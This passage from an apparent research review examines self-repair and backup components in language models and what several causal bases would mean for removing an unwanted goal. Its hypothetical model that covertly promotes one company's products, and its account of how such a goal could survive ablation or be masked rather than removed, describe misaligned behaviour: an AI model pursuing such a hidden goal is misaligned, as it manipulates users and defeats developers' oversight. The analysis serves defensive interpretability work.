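The Qwen neuron opposes the right verdict both before and after the signal is removed, but less afterwards. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict once the signal is gone. This effect is small, but it fits the pattern of an idle backup.

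Of the 52 counterweights, 33 have a negative intercept and 19 a positive one. Among the 19, eight go from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and the other eleven go from supporting it slightly, or doing nothing, to supporting it more. Most of the positive intercepts are tiny, including twelve in Llama that are all at or below 0.006, and the researchers tested whether the slopes differed from zero but did not test the intercepts. On this task, then, the deflationary view describes the largest counterweights well, because they are mostly cases of opposition released. The sample cannot show how common backups are, because the researchers chose units based on the words they affect and studied only one task at one position in the prompt.

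Ahmad and colleagues also stress that the capacity to compensate is already present before any ablation. The same is true of a backup, such as a hospital generator that is connected and fuelled before a power cut. Evidence that the unit was working against the answer all along would count against its being a backup, but the slope alone does not provide that evidence.

### The backup heads in GPT-2

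To test whether the deflationary view also explains the original case of self-repair, Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the linear law, all with negative slopes.

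Head 10.7, a negative name mover that suppresses copied words, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for backup head 11.2. The other negative name mover, 11.10, did not follow the law at first. Its response was curved because head 10.7 was passing on much of the core's influence. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

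The size of a head's slope again correlated with the weights, and the association came entirely from the query weights, which determine where a head attends. The rank correlation was 0.82 across the ten heads. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers change where later heads attend.

The seven include only four of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified: 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. The paper labels a fifth head, 11.6, a backup, but it is not on the original list. Of the other four on that list, 10.1 and 10.6 had no reliable slope, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core. These results depend somewhat on how the contributions are measured. With the reference values used in the true/false experiment, all ten later heads had reliable slopes. Without the data from the intact model, two of them no longer did, and a head that the core cannot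 influence began to show one.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported in GPT-2 is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model". But their appendix gives only the slopes of the backup heads, not the intercepts, so it does not show whether a backup head was opposing the right name or supporting it less than it could have.

Their own table gives reason for caution. Head 10.0 has a reliable negative slope of −0.055, which makes it a counterweight. Yet it is also one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues identified because they raise the score of the right name. A head with a negative slope can therefore still support the answer in the intact model.

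Measurements from *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggest that the backups are like this too. Their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were ablated. If we treat that ablation as a dose of 0, then own is 1.68 and γ is −1.11. This is an approximation, since zero ablation rarely gives a dose of exactly 0 and direct contributions are not the same as E. Still, both contributions are well above zero, so the backups as a group supported the right name before the ablation and more strongly afterwards.

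Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. They also saw the backup heads copying names on ordinary text. So these heads can copy names as the name movers do, and they do so in an undamaged model under the right circumstances.

The ablation therefore reduces the negative name movers' opposition to the answer and increases the backups' support for it, which the name movers' output was limiting. The backups did not oppose the answer, although one could say that the name movers opposed the backups.

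### How much rescaling can explain

Rushing and Nanda attribute a good deal of self-repair to the divisor, whereas Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

Rushing and Nanda compare how much rescaling changes the answer's whole logit with the amount one head was adding. In the earlier example, a 2% change to a logit of 10 is 0.2, which is 40% of the head's 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues compare how much rescaling changes a single unit's contribution with the change in that contribution. The same 2% changes a contribution of −0.5 by only 0.01, which is negligible if the contribution then rises by 1.

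The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, which reduces the divisor. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced one normal value with another, and at high doses they added more than they removed, which can lengthen the stream. Their check covered one counterweight in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. The 4.5% came from the largest dose, and the highest share within the range where the linear law holds was 0.6%. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the change they observed. They warn that the check does not apply to experiments that delete a component.

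The evidence also points away from rescaling for GPT-2's backups, which researchers did study by deletion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the known backups stood out more clearly from other heads when the normalisation was held fixed. For rescaling alone to raise the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, the divisor would have to shrink by an implausible amount, to about a third of its size. That would also have roughly tripled the contribution of the MLP layers and embeddings, which instead fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22.

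### What must remain for a behaviour to survive

Released opposition can reduce the damage from an ablation, but it cannot produce the right answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin, a later component subtracts 0.7, and nothing else contributes, so the margin is 0.3. Without the head, the later component has nothing to cancel, and the margin is 0. The self-repair is 0.7 by Rushing and Nanda's formula, but the model no longer favours the right answer.

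The same holds for any number of components. The margin is the sum of their direct contributions, apart from a constant. Removing opposition can raise a negative contribution to zero, but a sum of zeros and negative numbers is never positive. If the right answer still has a positive margin after an ablation, some other part of the model must be contributing positively to it.

That part could be a component with a slope of zero rather than a backup, contributing the same amount whether or not the other component is ablated. Then two parts of the model supported the answer before the ablation, and one of them still does. So a deflationist can accept that the behaviour survives while denying that anything took over. They are wrong to deny this only if some component supports the answer *more* after the ablation than before, as GPT-2's backups do.

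The answer affects which components can belong to a causal basis. A component that only subtracts from the right answer's score is not even a potential basis for giving that answer, however much self-repair it accounts for. A component that steadily supports the right answer helps produce it in the intact model, so it counts as operative. A component with a positive intercept and a negative slope is a backup, and how much of it belongs to the basis depends on what it contributes while the primary components are working.

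The linear law makes a perfectly idle backup unlikely. Its intercept and slope would have to cancel exactly for it to contribute nothing in the intact model, and it would start to oppose the answer if the primary signal rose above normal. A backup that stays idle over a range of normal signals and starts only when the primary fails would need a nonlinear response, flat at first and then rising. Ahmad and colleagues call this "genuine gating" and say that their results don't rule it out.

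## How much of a lost function the rest of the model restores

A second set of components can be a causal basis for a behaviour only if it is sufficient for that behaviour. Whether it is sufficient after an ablation depends on how much of the lost function the remaining components restore. Measurements in different models range from about a third of the loss to more than all of it.

### The Hydra effect

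McGrath and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner and tracked the logit of the word that the intact model ranked highest for each. They then resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation.

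Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top word's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering that score now lowered it less. Both kinds of compensation also occurred in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues measured the whole response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the repair was incomplete for every attention layer after the thirteenth.

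The relationship was most regular at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how complete it was. It would be 100% if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers that reduced their opposition, so the most regular compensation in the study was mainly released erasure. Later attention layers played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

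The earliest layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage, so any second basis probably shares these layers with the first.

### A toy model of erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues used a small equation to separate the two kinds of response:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is the output of a first component, f is the response of a second component, and y is the output of the system. Normally x equals u. An experimenter ablates the first component by setting x to 0, and y stays the same. Two different responses would produce this result:

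- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and otherwise f = u

The table shows both systems when u is 2.

| | Intact: x = 2 | Ablated: x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −2, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair | f = 0, y = 2 | f = 2, y = 2 |

Ablating the first component has a total effect of zero in both systems, but the first system had no output before the ablation, while the second still produces 2 after it. The second component needs only x as input if it erases x, but it needs its own access to u if it replaces x.

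The self-repair rule is a switch, so it would overcompensate for a partial failure. If x fell from 2 to 1, f would jump to 2 and y would be 3. A gradual response, f = u − x, gives the same results as the switch at x = 2 and x = 0 and keeps y at 2 in between. The gradual response is probably closer to how a real model behaves, since McGrath and colleagues measured roughly linear effects.

We cannot tell from a figure such as 70% whether the remaining components are sufficient. Under partial erasure, such as f = −0.7x, the measured repair is 70%, but the ablated system has no output left. Partial self-repair, f = 0.7(u − x), also gives 70%, but if u is 1, the ablation reduces y only from 1 to 0.7. The 70% in the Chinchilla model combines both kinds of response.

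### When partial repair is enough

A model's top answer can stay the same even if its logit falls. Suppose that "baseball" has a logit of 10 and "football" has 9, and that one component adds 2 to "baseball" and nothing to "football". If we ablate the component and the rest of the model doesn't compensate, "baseball" drops to 8 and "football" becomes the top answer. If the rest of the model restores 70% of the loss, "baseball" drops only to 9.4 and remains the top answer. But if "football" had started at 9.5, it would have become the top answer despite the same repair.

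In general, let m be the margin in the intact model, D the amount that the ablated component was adding to it, and r the fraction of D that the rest of the model restores. Then

margin after ablation = m − (1 − r)D

The right answer stays ahead if r is greater than 1 − m/D. This requires more than 50% repair in the first example and more than 75% in the second. If D is smaller than m, the right answer stays ahead even without repair.

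Whether the remaining components are sufficient depends on what we count as the manifestation, as does the number of bases in GPT-2. In the first example, they are sufficient to make "baseball" the top answer but not to give it a margin of at least 1.

We can also treat the disposition as a matter of degree, just as one glass can be more fragile than another. Suppose a program picks between the two words at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the first example, the chance of "baseball" is 73% in the intact model, 60% after the ablation with repair, and 27% without repair. Prior and her co-authors required the basis of a probabilistic disposition to be sufficient for the relevant chance. By that standard, the remaining components are a basis for the weaker disposition, with its 60% chance, but not a second basis for the original one. This seems the best description of partial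 repair because it specifies what the model can still do and treats the loss as partial.

A model can keep giving the right answer after an ablation even if no backup restores the lost function. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports an average margin of about 4.3 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the task about Mary and John. The researchers ablated some of the model's retrieval heads, which do the same job as GPT-2's name movers and had been adding about 0.85 to the margin. The margin fell by 0.58, to about 3.7. These figures are approximate because the intact margin comes from a different set of prompts. On a prompt with exactly these margins, the odds of the right name against the wrong one would fall from about 75 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Without any repair, the margin would have been about 3.5, and the right name would still have been far ahead.

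GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, provides better evidence. When the researchers ablated enough of its retrieval heads, the margin would have fallen below zero if no other component had responded, but the measured average stayed positive. The right name therefore stayed ahead on average only because other components responded. Released copy suppression contributed to the repair, but once twenty or more heads were ablated, the net response of the remaining heads and MLP layers was at least twice as large.

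### Repair in models of different sizes

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also compares six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, the researchers ablated enough retrieval heads to lower the margin by roughly 0.8, then measured the response on 2,000 new prompts. The table divides the repair into three parts. A negative final loss means the margin ended up higher than before the ablation.

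| Parameters | Removed | Restored by copy-suppression heads | Restored by other heads and MLP layers | Restored by rescaling | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
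| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

On average, the three smaller models recovered all of the lost function, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a third of it. In the smallest model, the recovery came mainly from reduced opposition to the function. In the next two sizes, almost all of it came from other heads, which looks much more like a backup.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. Yet when the researchers held that head at its ordinary output, the margin was only 0.10 lower than when the head was free to respond. When they also froze the copy-suppression heads, the drop grew to 0.82, slightly more than the ablated heads had been adding. The copy-suppression heads probably suppress the name less when the backup head cannot restore its score. One kind of repair can then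 replace the other, so freezing only the backup head underestimates its importance, just as ablating only a primary component underestimates that component's importance.

Backups still matter in the largest model. Freezing the 34 heads that responded most strongly raised its loss by 0.30, although the responses of all its attention heads added up to only 0.07. The researchers suggest that helpful changes in some heads may cancel harmful changes in others, but they have not tested this.

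Size alone does not determine how much a model repairs. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model restored 32% of what it lost, compared with about 70% in the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla model. The two experiments used different tasks and kinds of ablation, and one removed selected heads while the other removed whole layers. The Pythia comparison also included only one trained model of each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair in newer models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families, with up to 3 billion parameters.

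### Why self-repair exists

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues remark that protecting a model against a kind of damage it will never undergo looks like a waste of parameters.

The Chinchilla model was trained without any dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, although it may have strengthened it in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backups came from dropout. If so, a backup would be a real spare, which training produced because dropout sometimes switched other parts off.

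McGrath and colleagues propose that ordinary training might have an effect similar to dropout. Training changes the weights in small steps, and if a step occasionally broke a component, a network with spare capacity would lose less performance. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. It would explain why a model trained without dropout has backups, and those backups would again be spares. Direct evidence would have to show that components break often enough during training to make spares worthwhile. The hypothesis also does not obviously explain why larger Pythia models repair less.

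Some repair may instead be a side effect of correcting predictions that become too strong partway through the network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* applied the final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average margin rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. Copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had far more opposition to release. In models saved at several stages of training, stronger suppression broadly went with a larger excess over the final margin. This is only a correlation, and the excess disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other words instead of with the wrong name. If the hypothesis is right, it explains released opposition without a backup, but not the heads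 that increase their support.

Layers also correct each other when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers write to the residual stream. A similarity of 1 means that two outputs point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output. The pattern developed during the main phase of training. It was absent from the GPT-2 and Phi models, which the researchers tentatively connect with dropout, since dropout may discourage this kind of correction.

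Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's output as the next layer received it, and the correction grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output, some layers, mostly early ones, began to write in the *same* direction as the missing output. A layer that had merely stopped opposing its predecessor would have a similarity near zero, so this suggests that these layers partly replaced what was missing. The researchers warn that removing a whole layer's output creates an unnatural state, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the ordinary correction. They measured the direction of the output, which does not show how much of the model's behaviour survived.

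### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the next word, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, such as copying a name. The first to detect that the task is needed does it and probably also leaves a signal that it is complete. If we ablate this head, the task remains undone, and a later head with the same ability can do it.

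The backup would then be the same ability in another place, and "primary" would describe whichever capable head acted first. One behaviour could have many candidate bases, and different ones might produce it on different prompts.

Several findings support this picture. GPT-2's backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, as they would if they had the same ability as the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When the researchers added a head's output to the stream that head reads, some heads contributed less, as if the task were already complete, while others contributed more or showed a mixture of both responses. The picture also fits a 2024 finding by Lad and colleagues, cited in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), that deleting or swapping middle layers left 72% to 95% of a model's predictions unchanged.

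Other findings fit less well. Two of GPT-2's eight backups are in the same layer as two of the name movers, so their behavior cannot depend on whether those name movers have done the task. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, and point out that a complicated process such as S-inhibition would be hard to repeat in many layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later found weak signs of compensation for induction heads and S-inhibition heads, which makes this objection less serious.

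*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tests the completion signal more directly. The researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected backup heads but left it in place for all other components. If the backups relied on a signal directly from the retrieval heads, they should have started to contribute more. Their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it had risen when the researchers ablated the retrieval heads completely. In the Pythia models, then, the backups seem to respond to wider changes in the computation. A completion signal could still reach them through other components, but it probably doesn't come directly from the retrieval heads.

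Iterative inference is the best available explanation for backups that can do the primary components' job, while the correction of excessive predictions better explains recovery that occurs because other components oppose the prediction less. A model can contain both, and the Pythia results suggest that their proportions vary between models. Whether a component belongs to a causal basis depends on what it would cause now, not on its history or its usefulness in training.

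### Recovery from corrupted prompts

Models can also give the right answer when part of the *prompt* is damaged. Garg and Beck trained two small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and then replaced some of the numbers in new sequences. The larger model, with ten layers, still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. They also tested five language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, misspelled or replaced words.

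To trace the recovery, researchers ran a model on the corrupted text and replaced its internal state, one position at a time, with the state from the uncorrupted text. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, a replacement at a corrupted position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as one at an uncorrupted position. A few layers later, uncorrupted positions mattered more, and near the final layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The larger language models showed the same general shift.

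This differs from self-repair, and Garg and Beck call it "a related but distinct problem". Corrupting a prompt changes the stimulus and leaves the model intact. A sequence with one number missing often still contains enough information to work out the next one, so the usual mechanism may produce the answer from what is left. That would show that one basis works for a wider range of stimuli, much as a fragile glass breaks under many different blows, but not that the model has a second basis.

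In one of their experiments, they did damage the model internally, by ablating four, six or all eight of the attention heads in a single layer of the ten-layer model. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when averaged over the layers they tested, so the recovery does not usually depend on the heads of any one layer. But we cannot tell from accuracy whether the model never needed those heads or other components took over their work, and the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal. Finding self-repair would require measuring whether later components changed their contributions.

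The experiments are still relevant to the origin of self-repair because they show that a model can tolerate damage that was absent from its training. The ten-layer model was originally right half the time at 40% corruption. After Garg and Beck trained it further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, that level rose to 90%. Dropout could similarly strengthen self-repair in models that would have had some anyway.

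## What several bases mean for removing an unwanted goal

Suppose a language model has learned to promote one company's products. It recommends them when people ask for shopping advice, plays down rival products when it summarises reviews, and picks the company's services when it writes code. A goal in this sense is a disposition to bring about some outcome across many situations, even when that takes different actions. Developers who discovered such a goal would want to remove it and would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

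Researchers have demonstrated backups for narrow predictions, such as the next name in a sentence or the sport an athlete plays. Those experiments did not test goals, which a model might organise quite differently. We can still work out what removing a goal would require if it had several bases.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes a theoretical result that gives a general reason to expect some redundancy. If the training data have a hierarchical structure, gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate when one is lost. The result assumes this structure in the data, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is predicting a name or pursuing a goal.

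### Cut sets

A model needs only one minimal sufficient set to produce a behaviour, so researchers who want to end the behaviour must break all of them. Removing any one member breaks a set, so they need to remove a cut set, which is a group of components that includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.

For example, suppose that A and B together are enough for a behaviour, that A and C together are enough, and that D is enough alone:

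behaviour = (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR D

Every cut set must contain D, because removing D is the only way to break the set {D}. The other two sets share A, so removing A and D ends the behaviour. If A stays, B and C must both be removed along with D. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, D} and {B, C, D}.

| Removed | Sufficient sets that remain | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | {D} | continues |
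| B | {A, C} and {D} | continues |
| C | {A, B} and {D} | continues |
| D | {A, B} and {A, C} | continues |
| A and D | none | ends |
| B, C and D | none | ends |

Someone who ablated the four components one at a time would see the behaviour continue after each ablation, and might conclude that none of them mattered. Testing pairs would help, but only one of the six pairs ends the behaviour.

Removing a goal is harder because it may rely on different components in different situations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that even on the task about Mary and John, different prompt templates lead to systematically different circuits. If the model promotes products in shopping advice through {A, B} and in code through {E, F}, removing A ends the promotion in shopping advice but not in code. A cut set for the whole goal has to break every minimal sufficient set in every situation, including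 untested ones.

A circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what to remove. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that adds the output of an AND gate, with inputs P and Q, to the output of an OR gate, with inputs R and S. The smallest circuit that reproduces the system's behaviour contains P, Q and either R or S, but the smallest set whose removal ends the behaviour contains R, S and either P or Q.

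The usual search for circuits tends to miss inputs to OR gates. Chen and colleagues removed circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections from GPT-2 small on three tasks. At equal sizes, removing the circuits found by their combined search did noticeably more damage than removing those found by the usual search. The difference was largest for a gradient-based method that, by their analysis, finds no inputs to OR gates when used in the usual way.

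They also suggest that knowing the gates could help resolve conflicts between tasks. If an unwanted behaviour requires a particular connection but a useful skill has an alternative to it, cutting that connection should end the behaviour with little harm to the skill.

### When removing more does not do more

Reasoning with cut sets is valid only if adding a component never stops a sufficient set from working. This is not always true in language models, so removing more components can partly undo the effect of an earlier removal.

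In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on prompts with three different names. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit margin by 4.75 on average, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the outputs of the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, so these heads supported the right name while the circuit was working. When the circuit's outputs had already been replaced, replacing those of the other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.08.

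The larger removal probably did not restore the right answer. Wang and colleagues measured a normal margin of about 3.6 on this task. If the margin was similar here, removing the circuit left the model favouring the wrong name, and removing the other heads too left it with almost no preference.

A more worrying possibility is that a developer might end the unwanted behaviour by strengthening components that oppose it, while leaving every component that supports it in place. The behaviour could then return if the opposing components were later damaged. In the vocabulary of dispositions, the developer may have masked the goal without removing it.

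### The cost of a blind search

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them in combination means testing 10,296 pairs or 487,344 triples. Removing the three name movers and eight backups still left the right name ahead on average, so a cut set for this behaviour may need more than eleven heads, and there are about nine quadrillion ways to choose even eleven from 144. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form about 178 million triples, and including its neurons would add more combinations. Chen and colleagues warn that testing combinations makes circuit discovery an NP problem, presumably meaning that no known method stays fast as the network grows.

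Measuring how components interact can narrow the search. For any two components,

joint effect = effect of the first alone + effect of the second alone + interaction

An effect here is the amount by which an ablation lowers the margin. Suppose ending a behaviour counts as an effect of 1. If either component can sustain the behaviour without the other, removing one has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. If the behaviour needs both components, removing one or both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive interaction therefore suggests that both components must be removed to end the behaviour, while a negative one suggests that removing either might be enough.

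*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that in GPT-2 small, backup head 10.2 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers are removed, an interaction of +0.26. But for three heads on the original list of backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the interaction was at most 0.02 in size, so their effect is about the same with or without the name movers. These heads may still belong in a cut set, but as steady contributors to the behaviour rather than as replacements for the name movers.

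Removing components in pairs does not always reveal redundancy. If three components can each sustain a behaviour alone, removing any one or two of them leaves it unchanged, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. The behaviour changes only when all three are removed. With ten such components, researchers would see no effect until they had removed all ten.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

The worst case is a backup that has no effect at all until the primary components fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. The proof constructs a small example. With the logits reduced to a single number, its formula is

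strength of the answer = q + (1 − q)b

The variable q is 1 while the primary components work and 0 once they are gone. The backup's output, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when someone ablates the backup. The model also has an irrelevant component, n, which outputs 1 but whose output is not in the formula.

In the intact model q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero and the strength is 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating either the backup or n changes nothing. Small changes to either output also have no effect, so gradient-based methods find no difference between the two components. Their outputs are also the same. They can be distinguished only when q is 0, because the strength then equals b.

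| | Nothing else ablated | Backup ablated | Irrelevant component ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary components working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary components removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proof covers only methods that assess each component by its own output, its sensitivity and the effect of ablating it alone. A method that compares components with one another, or reads the connections between them from the weights, might still find the backup. But the proof does show that a developer cannot rule out a backup by ablating each component of an intact model one at a time and finding nothing.

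Testing again after a first removal avoids the problem and takes little compute. For GPT-2's name task, the double ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes 283 passes over the prompts, compared with 487,344 for a blind search of all triples. The change in a head's effect includes every interaction between that head and the removed group, whether it involves one name mover or all three, so the combinations don't need separate tests. Gradient-based estimates made before and after the removal separated the known backups from other heads almost as well as full ablations did (0.938 compared with 0.941), which could make the approach practical for much larger models.

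The method needs a good first removal. In the example with A, B, C and D, someone who removed D first would find on the next test that removing A ends the behaviour. Someone who removed B first would learn nothing from the next test, because {A, C} and {D} would both remain and no single removal breaks both. Researchers who studied the name task already knew about the name movers, but those who study a goal may not know where to begin.

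In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no starting set. It gives every component an adjustable score, draws random sets of components, favoring high scores, and raises the scores of components in sets whose ablation does a lot of damage. The sets start large, so that the method can detect damage that occurs only when several components are removed together, and then shrink to separate important components from the rest. The researchers tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the circuits it found damaged the corresponding task more than removing those found by several faster methods. The method finds good candidates for a cut set, but it does not prove that no sufficient set remains.

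*Slaying the Hydra* also proposes two measures of a removal. The first, called kill, compares it with ablating every candidate component:

kill = loss from ablating the circuit / loss from ablating all candidates

A circuit could score high on kill because removing it damages the whole model. The second measure, net, therefore subtracts the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. It also caps kill at 1, so a circuit doesn't score higher if removing it does more damage than ablating everything. Without the cap, GPT-2's 26-head circuit would have a kill of about 1.3, because removing it causes a loss of 4.75, against 3.68 for ablating everything.

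### Cutting a signal that the backups share

Removal would be much easier if all the backups depended on one earlier signal. In the three-component system described earlier, the behaviour needs U, which produces the signal, and either the primary component A or its backup B. The minimal cut sets are {U} and {A, B}. With nine more backups, a developer would have to remove either all eleven later components or just U.

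GPT-2's name circuit is at least partly like this. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups copy names when they receive the name movers' input, which suggests that both groups respond to the same stimulus. The S-inhibition heads also influence several later heads at once. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating one of them, head 8.6, halved the harm that each negative name mover did to the margin (from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7, and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10). The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on earlier heads. Their interaction with the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads was negative in all 36 pairs, as one would expect of successive steps in a chain.

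But the early signal may have its own backups. GPT-2, for example, has four S-inhibition heads and two ways of detecting the repeated name. The model may also use an early signal for other tasks, so cutting it could harm performance on those tasks more than removing a few specialised heads at the end would.

Cutting the signal might also change the behaviour without ending it. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers could still copy a name but might pick the wrong one. Similarly, a model that lost the signal identifying its favoured company might keep pushing products at people who had not asked for them, but from a wider range of companies.

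Some evidence, including Rushing and Nanda's impression about previous-token and induction heads, suggests that models compensate less for the loss of earlier components. But their study measured only direct effects on the answer's score, so it could easily miss an early backup, which would mostly work by restoring a signal that later components use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the standard way of measuring direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output, and that this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence, because they did great damage by ablating the earliest layers, although ablating a whole layer also removes any backups within it. The case for targeting early components is promising but weak.

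*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search for a second circuit. The researchers studied how four models represent animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Animacy is broader than a single name but is still not a goal. In each model, they found the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for reproducing the model's behaviour, removed its connections, and ran the same search on what was left. In all four, they found almost nothing else that could reproduce the behaviour.

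This is encouraging for removal because it suggests that removing one complete circuit can be enough. It is weaker evidence that the models had no backups. If a primary route and its backup both need U, removing the whole primary route also disables the backup. The search could therefore find only a second circuit that shared no essential connection with the first. The researchers also note that a backup might be spread over a much larger set of connections or require a different search to find.

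### What would show that the goal has gone

A developer removes a goal by removing the disposition, whatever its causal basis. Because no one can test every prompt, developers would also want evidence from inside the model, and the four views differ on what to look for.

| View of the basis | Internal evidence that the goal has gone | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Several bases | No sufficient set remains for any situation | Search the altered model for another sufficient set |
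| One larger basis | The circuit was mapped completely, backups included, and no working part of it remains | Compare the map with the model under further ablations, then remove the whole circuit |
| Only the working mechanism | Nothing in the altered model now produces the outcome | Repeat the causal analysis on the altered model |
| Opposition released, no backup | No component still supports the outcome once the main signal is at zero | Reduce the signal by degrees and measure each contribution |

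Suppose a developer removes A from the system with U, A and B, and B takes over. The model still pursues the goal, but the developer could truthfully report that the goal's basis has been destroyed. This holds whether "basis" means only the mechanism that was working before the removal or the whole assembly, which has lost a part. On either view, destroying the basis is not enough to show that the goal has gone.

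The views also differ on whether to let the rest of the model respond during a test. Researchers should hold other components at their ordinary outputs to find out which components are working, as the Halpern–Pearl test does, but leave them free to find out what a removal achieves. *Slaying the Hydra* reports that in GPT-2, the backups scored higher than the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14, when the rest of the model was free to respond. The name movers scored higher, 1.16 to 0.60, when the researchers averaged over tests that held various later components fixed. A developer who relied only on the second set of scores would target the name movers and might be surprised by how little their removal achieved.

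The deflationary view leads to different advice about what to delete. If a component contributes more to a behaviour after the primary components are gone, a developer looking for a second basis might take it for a backup and remove it too. That could be a mistake if the component had only been opposing the behaviour less. For example, ablating head 10.7 in GPT-2 lowers the margin by 0.27 when the name movers are gone, which makes it look like part of a backup route, but *raises* the margin by 1.25 when they are intact. If a developer had only weakened the name movers, or if later training restored them, deleting head 10.7 could leave the behaviour stronger than it was at the start. Gradually reducing the name movers' signal would reveal this before the developer deleted anything.

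## What attempts to remove learned behaviour have found

Researchers have removed facts, concepts and harmful tendencies from language models, then looked for them and often found them again. A behaviour's return does not by itself show that it had a second causal basis, because a behaviour can return for at least three reasons and only one of them involves a backup.

### Three reasons why a behaviour returns

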